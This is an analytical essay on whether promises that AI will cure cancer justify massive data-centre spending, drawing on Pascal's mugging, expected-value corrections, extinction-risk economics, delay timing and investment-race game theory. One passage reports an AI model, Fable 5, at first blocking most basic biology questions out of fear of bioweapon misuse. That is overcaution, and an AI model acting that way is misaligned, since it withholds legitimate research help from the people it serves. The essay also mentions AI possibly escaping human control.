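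Yudkowsky found a partial way out. Suppose that the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely to appear if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. Seeing it raises the chance that he is honest from 1/*N* to a billion/*N*, and the expected benefit of paying becomes a billion lives. The victim should then pay, despite being almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky found this state of mind odd but knew of no better solution. He liked that the victim responds to the strength of the evidence and not to the size of the promise. The same rule suits data centres, since an advocate who promises galaxies instead of a cancer cure has supplied no further evidence.

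But the leverage penalty does not show that large claims about the future are false. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could hold about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. Only about 100 billion humans have lived so far, so the starting chance of being among the few who can influence all those lives is about 1 in 10⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome those odds, and he thinks people get that much just by seeing that they live on Earth.

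In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) argue that Pascal considered the tiny chance of a reward if he paid but overlooked the tiny chance of a reward if he refused. Another visitor with magical powers might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for keeping his wallet. If Pascal has no reason to think this less likely, the two possibilities cancel and he should keep his money. The mugger misleads him by drawing attention to only one of them. Asking for the wallet also makes the mugger's offer less credible, because someone with unlimited powers would have little need for it.

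This "many muggers" reply is more careful than a rule of ignoring small chances, because it applies only when the rewards on both sides are equal. Hiller and Hasan give the example of a pointless drive, which has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better. The two chances don't cancel out, so the driver should count the difference.

Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of answer in 2007. He argued that the two possibilities would have to cancel perfectly, because with numbers as large as the mugger's, even a tiny difference in probability would outweigh everything else. Hiller and Hasan reply that one possibility may be slightly more likely, but Pascal has no reason to think it is the mugger's. This reply is persuasive while Pascal has only the mugger's word, but less so once he has weak evidence for one side, as people who argue about AI usually do.

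The reply works fairly well for the limitless future. Building faster might bring a vast future closer, but it might also increase the risk of losing it. An advocate who counts that future in favour of building must first show that any added risk doesn't outweigh the benefit of reaching it sooner. The reply doesn't work for the cancer promise, because nobody thinks that leaving a data centre unbuilt is as likely to cure cancer as building it. Money saved on the data centre might help medicine in other ways, but that is an ordinary opportunity cost.

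Cohen's *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety* offers a practical version of the same advice. Someone who pays every stranger claiming to be an alien in need will have nothing left for a real one, so they should ask for evidence that sets this stranger apart from the others. Public funders are in the same position, because backers of fusion power, new antibiotics and space travel can also describe enormous benefits.

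### Why rough estimates need cutting

An honest estimate based on little evidence can mislead in the same way as a mugger's promise. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5 stars. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate corrected for this by adding ten imaginary average reviews, of 3.66 stars each, to every beer. A beer with three perfect reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

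Karnofsky wanted people to treat estimates of a project's value in the same way. They should start with a prior, which is what they would expect of such a project before seeing the estimate, and then move towards the estimate only as far as its reliability allows. When both the prior and the error follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is

(prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance).

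Variance measures how widely values spread, so a rough estimate has a large error variance. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and someone estimates that a project is worth 10. If the estimate has an error variance of 99, the adjusted value is

(0 ÷ 1 + 10 ÷ 99) ÷ (1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 99) = 0.1.

The estimate gets only 1% of the weight, so the project is worth a hundredth of what its backers calculated. A more reliable estimate would be discounted much less.

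| Error variance | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value of an estimate of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 9 | 10% | 1 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.1 |

A mugger's promise does even worse. Karnofsky supposes that the typical error in the claim is as large as the claim itself. A promise of *X* is then worth *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a promise of 10 and about 0.001 for a promise of 1,000. Beyond a certain point, a larger promise is worth less. A rule of thumb that looks strict can therefore be far too generous. Someone who assumes a 99.99% chance that a promise of a million is worthless still values it at 100, while the formula puts it at about one millionth.

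GiveWell asked Dario Amodei to work out this mathematics, long before he ran Anthropic. He wrote in the comments that, in Karnofsky's view, maximising expected value may be the right goal, but explicit calculations of it usually mislead because they are too hard to get right.

The philosopher Toby Ord accepted the need for adjustment but objected that a bell curve is the wrong shape for the prior in a mugging. His objection also matters for medicine, because a bell curve makes extreme successes almost impossible, while a few discoveries, such as vaccines and antibiotics, account for much of the benefit of medical research. A prior that allows for rare, enormous successes would reduce a large estimate by less. The 0.1 in the example therefore only illustrates how the correction works, and it would be wrong to divide every forecast about AI by 100.

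Projects also tend to fall short of their estimates because people choose the ones that look best. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains this effect, which Smith and Winkler analysed in 2006. If several projects are all worth nothing, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the highest estimate is probably too high, so whoever picks that project will usually be disappointed. The average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three projects and about two with 30.

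One reader of the article showed how this can change a decision. He imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each marked with an estimate of how many coins it held. One estimate, of 50, was accurate to within a coin or so. The other nine were very rough, and the highest of them was 60. Those nine boxes actually held 45 coins each, so the box marked 50 was the best choice. An investor comparing a well-understood hospital trial with dozens of speculative AI projects faces the same risk of being misled by the highest estimate. The public does too, because it mostly hears about the most exciting forecast rather than the average one.

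The usual remedy, Karnofsky's, is to pull the rougher estimates further towards a prior, but somebody still has to choose the prior. Relying on instinct doesn't remove the problem either, because, as Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out, informal judgement also involves uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option.

Estimates of very small probabilities have an extra bias. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, supposes that a person is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. If the true chance is 1 in 10¹⁵, the guesses might be 1 in 10¹⁴, 1 in 10¹⁵ and 1 in 10¹⁶. Their average is 3.7 times the true chance, because the high guess adds much more than the low one takes away. In an example with larger errors, Pascal should divide an estimate of 1 in 10¹² by 225, so he would refuse a mugger whose offer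 had a hundredfold expected return before the correction.

Pascal would still accept a thousandfold return, so the correction reduces the problem without solving it. Oddly, it also means that when his estimate comes out surprisingly low, he should raise it, and so trust the least trustworthy muggers more than he otherwise would. Russell thinks the lesson matters most for people choosing between something well understood, such as malaria nets for children, and a speculative machine that might help far more people. They should expect to overrate the machine even if nobody is trying to cheat them.

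### Evidence that would change the answer

Karnofsky gives more weight to a conclusion when several unrelated lines of analysis support it. Under the formula, one estimate of 10 with an error variance of 99 is worth 0.1. Eleven such estimates have a combined error variance of 9 and are together worth 1. This holds only if their errors are independent. If eleven AI executives draw on the same trends and have similar financial interests, their forecasts may deserve little more weight than a single forecast.

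Evidence from people who don't sell computing power would help more, especially if it tested a prediction that could have failed. Clinical trials are a good source of such evidence. So far, AI-discovered drugs have passed phase II at about the usual rate. Suppose a sceptic gives a 5% chance to the claim that AI has doubled that rate from 40% to 80%, and otherwise expects no change. If 8 of the next 10 drugs passed, that result would be about 28 times as likely if the claim were true as if the rate were still 40%. The sceptic should then raise the claim's probability from 5% to about 60%.

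This would show that AI improves drugs, but not that medicine needs more data centres. To test that, a company or government could randomly assign cancer laboratories to receive either a large allowance of computing power or patient data of the same value. If the laboratories given computing power made faster progress, that would be far stronger evidence for building more data centres than any executive's forecast. If they didn't, advocates would have a reason to spend less on chips.

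Nobody can do anything similar for the limitless future. The spending would break even at a 1 in 2 quintillion chance of gaining the galaxies and would be a terrible waste at a hundredth of that chance, but no experiment could distinguish between these two probabilities. An advocate can still gather evidence on nearer questions, such as whether AI speeds up science in general, and base the argument on benefits that people can estimate instead of on the galaxies.

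### One small part of a large project

A single project may add very little to the chance of a breakthrough, even when the breakthrough is likely. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) argues that this smaller chance determines whether an argument is a Pascal's mugging. In his example, a stranger offers to save everyone from hell in exchange for someone's wallet, and insists that this isn't a mugging because the chance of hell is 50%. Thornley says this defence fails because handing over the wallet is still extremely unlikely to make the difference.

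Yudkowsky takes nearly the opposite view. In any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar has only a tiny chance of deciding the outcome. He thinks this is unavoidable and harmless, and that an effort can fairly be called a Pascal's Wager only if its whole route to success is improbable. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Thornley's post similarly points out that many small actions can add up to a significant change.

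They can both be right, because small chances can come about in different ways. Each of the half a million chips in a one-gigawatt data centre adds only a minute chance of a cure, but each accounts for only about $82,000 of the $41 billion cost. If the whole data centre is worth its price, the average chip is too, so it would be inconsistent to approve the data centre but reject each chip as a Pascal's mugging. Handing over a wallet to the stranger is different, because there is no reason to think that even a million wallets would save anyone from hell.

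But when applied to data centres, Yudkowsky's test should consider how much the whole build-out raises the chance that AI succeeds, not the chance that it succeeds with existing computing power. If the build-out raises that chance by several percentage points, each project is a small part of a reasonable gamble. If it adds almost nothing, the medical case for the spending is weak, but it becomes a Pascal's mugging only if its defenders respond by promising even larger benefits.

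## What if the same technology could also do great harm?

Most of the calculations so far have compared the value of a possible cure with the money spent. But AI that understands biology well enough to cure cancer might also help someone design a deadly virus, and AI that can run research by itself might escape human control. Anyone who justifies building data centres by a small chance of a cure must also weigh a small chance of disaster against building them, because the same reasoning, multiplying a low probability by a very large outcome, applies to both.

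A small risk of great harm would be enough to cancel the medical benefit. On Murphy and Topel's figures, $700 billion of spending is repaid if it makes a cure 1.4 percentage points more likely. At the value per life behind those figures, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $2,100 trillion, so an extra 1 in 3,000 chance of losing them all would cancel that $700 billion gain.

Many AI researchers think the total risk is far higher than that. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of AI's existential risk, roughly the chance that it causes human extinction or something comparably bad, was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These are guesses about AI as a whole, and any one group of data centres adds only part of the risk.

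When neither the benefit nor the harm has a limit, expected value may give no answer at all. Suppose the St Petersburg game could also bring losses. If the first heads comes on an odd-numbered flip *n*, humanity gains 2ⁿ units of value, and if *n* is even, it loses 2ⁿ. Multiplying each result by its probability gives

1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … ,

and the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever. Adding two gains for every loss gives 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which grows without limit. Adding two losses for every gain makes the total fall without limit. All three sums contain the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so expected value can't say whether the game is worth playing.

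This problem is deeper than the one in the many-muggers reply, where two equally likely possibilities cancel. Here the sum has no value even though the player knows every probability exactly. An advocate who appeals to limitless benefits but admits that limitless harm is possible can't use expected value to show that building is better. The sum would have a value again if there were limits on how good and how bad outcomes could get.

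### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones has worked out how much risk of extinction AI's benefits could justify. In his models, extinction is a finite loss, and the gains from wealth usually have a ceiling. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure he made up for illustration.

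A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain in consumption from AI, so using AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, though, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the 1% risk then cancels out the 10% gain.

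How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's level. When γ is 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c* years of consumption, which reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 when people are 57% richer, after 4.5 years and with a 4% chance of extinction. When γ is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the start, and they shouldn't use AI at all.

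Jones also considers a one-time gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or brings lasting benefits. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting. "Infinite consumption" stands for a singularity, in which growth speeds up until people become limitlessly rich.

| What AI brings if it goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
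| 10% growth, and life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, and life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 2 or 3, infinite consumption justifies barely more risk than 10% growth does, because both bring people close to the upper limit on well-being. When γ is 1 or below, there is no upper limit, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in return for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing.

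Longer life changes the answer much more than wealth does. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both are about whether people are alive, so extra years don't lose value the way extra income does. This helps the medical case for AI less than it may seem to, because the table assumes an extra century of life and a cancer cure would add about three years. With three extra years and no extra growth, Jones's formula gives a largest acceptable risk of about 1.5%, whether γ is 2 or 3. Even that assumes the cure is certain and would never arrive without AI. If AI only brought it forward by five years, the benefit would be about a fifteenth as large, and the acceptable risk would be roughly 1 in 1,000.

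Caring more about the future can either raise or lower the extinction risk worth accepting for AI's benefits. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, Jones finds that a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen life, because extinction then destroys more of what people value. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future generations would live longer too.

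The 91.2% deserves little weight because it depends on the assumption that the death rate would never improve without AI, which is hard to believe over such a long future. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that this could justify lower limits.

### What is it worth spending to reduce the risk?

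Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger arises within the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income a year could be worthwhile, provided that the spending reduces the danger.

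To allow for how well it works, Jones multiplies three numbers. The first is the effectiveness of spending, for which he takes a low value: raising spending by 1% cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level. The second is a 1% risk of extinction, and the third is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times annual consumption. The result,

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

is roughly the share of GDP to spend each year. A more detailed version assumes that money could remove at most half of the risk, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of that. It recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

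Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. He drew the initial risk from between 0% and 2%, and the share of it that could be removed from between 0% and 100%. In 65% of the runs, the best budget was at least 1% of GDP a year, and the average was 8.1%. These figures don't include any value for future generations.

But in 33% of the runs, the best budget was zero. In the detailed version, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If spending were one-fifth as effective, that dollar would buy only 60 cents' worth, and the best budget would be zero. The 65% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that safety spending is worthwhile. There is no good evidence on how far a dollar of research lowers the risk. One per cent of American GDP is about $315 billion a year, and the field probably has far too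 few qualified researchers to use that much well.

Some precautions must be worth buying if the risk is anywhere near 1%, and if building data centres adds to that risk, the cost of those precautions should count as part of the cost of building. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Such a tax would make builders help pay to reduce the danger, and would slow building a little.

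### Does delay cost lives?

Slowing AI development has a downside too. In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", as Fortune (2023) reported. His examples, quoted by TechRadar, were car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. The word "murder" adds nothing to his argument, since it would apply at least as well to releasing an AI that killed people. People who favour caution also take the downside of delay seriously. An essay in Planned Obsolescence notes that about 150,000 people die every day, nearly all of them from causes that advanced enough technology could prevent, but it still favours much slower AI development.

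Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the most careful version of the argument. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, Bostrom calculates, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Building it now would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

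(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%.

If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between building at once and never building. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the harm from ordinary deaths during a further delay would equal the benefit from added safety. The table shows the results of his simplest timing formula.

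| Chance of killing everyone if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of its level a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves quickly, and nearly useless if it improves very slowly. Under the formula, launching at once is therefore the best choice even at a 50% risk of extinction, if that risk falls by only 1% a year.

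Bostrom's fuller models discount future years, allow for a better life after superintelligence, and let extra years lose some of their value. Most of the optimal delays are still short. He suggests moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it, because researchers learn most from testing the real system. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to Jones's framework, and after a later correction to the code, a pause is also the best choice there in some cases.

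But Bostrom's simplest formula overstates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, to match an average of 40 years left to live. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people are still too young to be in much danger of dying. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the actual death rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to around ten years.

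The same death rate gives a simple test of any proposed delay. Even if AI could end all deaths on the day of its launch, about 0.75% of the people now alive would die during a one-year delay. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI could only cure cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year, a cut of about 0.12 points would be enough. As an invented example, if the risk is 10% and a year of safety research removes a tenth of it, the cut is one percentage point. The delay would then save about a third more lives than it lost if AI could end all deaths, and about eight times as many as it lost if AI could only cure cancer.

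Delaying AI by a year might also delay cures by less than a year. Martin Borch Jensen, who founded Gordian Biotechnology, told Transformer that AI will be "bottlenecked" wherever researchers need data they can't produce on a large scale.

Delay is only worth the harm it causes if people use the time well. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary pause might become permanent. The length of a delay matters as much as its purpose. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want an indefinite treaty against advanced AI, which could lead to far more deaths than a six-month delay for testing. Andreessen's phrase "any deceleration" covers both the treaty and the six-month delay.

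### Whose lives, and who decides?

Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are alive now. He acknowledges this, and according to a note on the online version, an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. But when Bostrom also counted future people in 2003, he concluded that safety was worth delays of millions of years.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the 2026 paper also ignores what living people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom could reply that nobody asks dying patients to consent to a delay. That would be a good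 answer to a demand for unanimous consent, but a majority vote would include those patients.

Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to favour an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Emma Pierson, the Berkeley professor with a high genetic risk of breast cancer, is an exception. She was 35 when she wrote *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* for The Atlantic in June 2026, a few weeks after surgeons had removed her ovaries. Her mother, who has the same mutation, was diagnosed with breast cancer at 45. Pierson wrote that she was "rooting for delays" and hoped GPT-6 would be a disappointment.

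According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), her reasons include not only the risk of extinction but also society's need for more time to deal with AI's effects on jobs, inequality, surveillance and war. The models of Jones and Bostrom include none of these other harms, so they probably overstate how fast AI should be developed.

Pierson's choice is strong evidence that someone can want a cure badly and still prefer caution. But she doubts AI will cure cancer soon, so she expects to give up less by being cautious than she would if she believed Amodei's forecast. A patient with advanced cancer might reasonably choose differently.

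### A data centre is not the whole of AI

Jones and Bostrom ask whether and when to develop advanced AI, a much broader question than whether to build more data centres. The same data centre can be used to train a more powerful model, run an existing one for a hospital, or test whether a model is safe. But the lab Gan describes uses much of its computing power to develop new models, so new capacity probably speeds up the development of the most advanced AI.

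Still, one data centre accounts for only part of the risk from AI, just as it accounts for only part of the chance of a cure. If an extra gigawatt of data-centre capacity brings powerful AI forward by a month, both the cures and the dangers arrive about a month sooner. The added danger comes from having one month less for safety work, and it could be small if safety researchers get a good share of the new computing power. If another company would buy the chips anyway, cancelling the project barely changes the risk.

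Limits on data centres can still affect safety. Bostrom points out that a tax on data centres would probably slow AI somewhat, even if a government imposed it for other reasons. He also warns that if hardware keeps improving during a pause in AI development, AI could advance dangerously fast once the pause ends. A government planning a long pause would therefore have a reason to slow data-centre construction as well.

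### Would medical AI be safer?

Another option is for AI companies to shift from AI that improves itself to cancer research, as Thayer (2026) proposes in *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*. That could reduce the risk if it slowed self-improvement. But a general model built for cancer research could still help someone make a weapon, because the danger depends on what the model can do and who can use it. Safeguards can also reduce the medical benefit. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it at first blocked most basic biology questions because it feared that people might use the model to make bioweapons. As the Atlantic essay points out, this made Fable 5 far less useful for cancer research than weaker models.

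Specialised programs avoid much of this problem. A program that reads mammograms can't design a virus, and AlphaFold can't write software or carry out a plan of its own. In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, Javorsky discusses realistic uses of AI in drug development, clinical trials and medical bureaucracy. Most of these should carry little risk of catastrophe. A few specialised tools still need strict controls, because a program that designs helpful proteins might also design toxins.

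The main drawback of specialised tools is that they may achieve less than the virtual biologists Amodei imagines. For cancer, that is probably acceptable, because even a guaranteed cure would justify only a small risk of extinction. People who hope to live for centuries have a stronger reason to want general AI, but the officials and executives who defend data centres by promising to cure cancer are offering the public a much smaller benefit.

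## Is it better to commit now or to build in stages?

A slower pace gives people time to make AI safer and to find out whether the spending works. A company can build one gigawatt of data-centre capacity, see what it achieves, and then decide whether to build another nine. Economists use the term "option value" for what someone gains by keeping a decision open until they know more.

### What the right to stop is worth

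Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for decisions about land. Suppose a government can preserve a forest or clear it for farming, and nobody yet knows what the forest is worth. Clearing it is permanent, while preserving it for now leaves both choices open. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces the unknown value with its average, and so misses this advantage. If *A* and *B* are the later values of clearing and preserving, and E means expected value, the advantage is

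E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*]).

The first term describes someone who learns the values before choosing, and the second describes someone who has to choose using only their averages. The difference is never negative, because people can ignore useless information.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied similar reasoning to business investment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the two theories are mathematically equivalent, using their example of a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Suppose the factory costs $1,600, which its owner can never recover. A widget sells for $200 now, but next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now is worth

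$200 + $200 ÷ 0.1 − $1,600 = $600.

Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth

½ × ($300 + $300 ÷ 0.1 − $1,600) ÷ 1.1 ≈ $773.

Building now would make money, but waiting is still better. Fisher stresses that waiting has this value only if the investor will learn something in the meantime and can still change the plan. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that the gain from waiting varies from case to case. One study of Costa Rican forests found that this gain mattered much less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly.

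An investor can also divide a project into stages and use the first to test whether the rest is worth building. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 10% chance of paying 900. Spending all 100 at once has an expected value of −10. The investor could instead spend 10 on a test, then spend the other 90 only if the project passes.

| What the builder does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
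| Spends 100 at once | 0.1 × 900 − 100 | −10 |
| Uses a perfect test | 0.1 × (900 − 90) − 10 | 71 |
| Uses a perfect test, but the delay cuts the prize by a fifth | 0.1 × (720 − 90) − 10 | 53 |
| Uses a test that half of the doomed projects also pass, with no delay | 0.1 × 900 − 0.55 × 90 − 10 | 30.5 |
| Uses a test that tells nothing | 0.1 × 900 − 90 − 10 | −10 |

(The 0.55 is the 10% of projects that will succeed plus half of the 90% that won't.)

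The same holds for a project that looks worthwhile from the start. If the prize were 1,100, spending everything at once would have an expected value of 10, but a perfect test that caused no delay would raise it to 91.

Testing first can also be a mistake. If the chance of success is 50% instead of 10%, committing at once is worth 350, while a perfect test whose delay reduces the prize by a fifth is worth only 305. With these numbers, the builder should skip the test whenever the chance of success is above one in three. So people who disagree about how fast to build may actually disagree about the odds. Someone who is nearly sure that computing power will cure cancer would lose a lot by waiting for a test that would teach them little.

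A long delay can be harmful even when success is doubtful. In 2020 the US government paid companies to manufacture Covid vaccines before trials had shown that they worked. It risked wasting the money because each month of waiting would have led to many deaths.

### The case for speed

Power and chips take a long time to arrive. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that AI infrastructure "must be planned years before it is needed". *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) lists the main obstacles, including permits, land, local opposition and queues for grid connections. A company that waits for proof of demand may have to wait several more years for electricity.

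Long lead times are mainly a reason to start early on the slow parts of a data centre, which are also the cheaper parts. A company could secure the power now and wait to buy the computing equipment, which is about two-thirds of the cost, until the site is nearly ready. Waiting saves less than it seems to, because chips have waiting lists too and the building earns nothing while it is empty.

Some lessons can be learned only by building. In *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature*, Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024) study an investor who learns faster by investing more, and find that under some conditions the best plan is to invest gradually. This is a good argument for starting to build, but a weaker one for building everything at once. Advocates of building quickly can still answer that a small test may not show what a very large system can do. If ten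 gigawatts would produce a model that one gigawatt can't, disappointing results from the first gigawatt might stop a project that would have succeeded.

Rivalry between countries also matters. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the countries that host the build-out will shape how people use AI, and that authoritarian governments would use AI for repression and military dominance if they took the lead. They would also be more likely to hide failures, which raises the risk of catastrophic accidents. These are serious reasons for democracies to keep up, but they have little to do with medicine. A cancer cure discovered first in China would still work on American patients, though they might have to wait longer or pay more for it.

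Heads of technology companies make a commercial case for committing now. NBC DFW reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He added that Google could still use the equipment if it bought too much. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the same week that many companies might be overbuilding, perhaps by billions of dollars. He still called their decisions rational, because a company that fell behind would be "out of position" in the most important technology for the next 10 to 15 years.

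### Why hurrying can pay a company and cost society

Pichai said that underinvesting was the greater risk "for us", meaning Google. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, published days earlier by the investor David Cahn, explains why the same may not be true of society. (Capex, or capital expenditure, is spending on long-lived equipment.) Cahn asks readers to imagine owning the only AI company in the world and knowing for certain that AI will be as important as the internet. He thinks they would wait for some revenue, see how new cooling systems performed, put power stations in the right places, and avoid committing to several years of spending in advance.

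Companies hurry because rivals might take the customers, land and power first. Cahn concludes that the dispute over capital spending is about how fast to spend, rather than how much. Optimism about AI can even be a reason to wait, because today's data centres will be out of date sooner if models and chips improve quickly.

*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently. In an invented example, two companies compete for a market worth 100. Each can build slowly for 20 or fast for 40. If they build at the same speed, they split the market equally. Otherwise, the faster company takes 90 of it. The table shows the first company's profit.

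| | Rival builds slowly | Rival builds fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds slowly | 30 | −10 |
| Company builds fast | 50 | 10 |

Building fast is better for each company whatever its rival does, so both build fast and together make 20 instead of the 60 they would have made by going slowly. Goswami thinks companies accept this because falling behind could destroy them, while overinvesting costs only money. But overinvesting could also threaten their survival, since Wachter and Wachter warn that the five largest American technology companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending.

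*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, estimates how much companies are overinvesting in AI. Its model treats AI as a contest for a few dominant positions and uses inputs from company accounts and disclosed deals. It puts investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times if demand responds less to price. If the lower figure applied to the $720–740 billion that the four largest builders plan to spend in 2026, about $240 billion of it would be excess. Companies can overinvest in AI even if it is useful. The BIS's annual report, as Fortune (2026) describes it, says AI cuts the time some tasks take by 20% to 50%, but still warns that companies are over-committing.

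Epoch AI's GATE model, which favoured far more investment, leaves out competition between companies, so it can't measure what a race wastes.

The invented example and company accounts leave out most of what patients would gain from an earlier cure. In the example, building fast costs the two companies 40 more in total, so society still gains overall if the extra speed is worth more than 40 to customers and patients. Sequoia Capital also expects start-ups to benefit, because competition should push down the price of using AI. An advocate could therefore accept everything Cahn says about the race and still defend it, but would have to show that the faster pace brings cures forward by enough to justify the wasted spending.

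### Can the builders still stop?

OpenAI presents its spending as staged. Friar wrote that "technical and commercial milestones help determine when projects advance", and that the company looks at user growth, customers' commitments, revenue, how fully it uses its equipment, and progress in its models. This is more cautious than Altman's earlier goal of a gigawatt every week. But "help determine" is vague, and Friar gave no figure at which OpenAI would halt a project. None of the measures concerns medicine, so OpenAI could meet every milestone without getting closer to a cure.

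Commercial milestones can also be misleading when AI companies invest in one another and then buy one another's products. AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* argues that such circular deals distort decisions, and Goswami describes the invested money reappearing as demand. In the earlier example, more of the doomed projects would then pass the test.

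Deciding in steps is also worth little if the builder can't stop. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how businesses adopt AI, cites three requirements for a real option: a credible right to act later, a limited loss, and a meaningful decision still to make. Many of the largest contracts seem not to meet the first two. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), Anthropic cannot cancel $441.7 billion of its $671.5 billion in contracts for computing power. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave those deals only in special cases, such as a serious breach that the supplier doesn't fix. It can partly cancel another $218 billion.

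OpenAI has signed $730.4 billion of contracts, and public documents don't show whether it can cancel $688 billion of them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much freedom its milestones give it.

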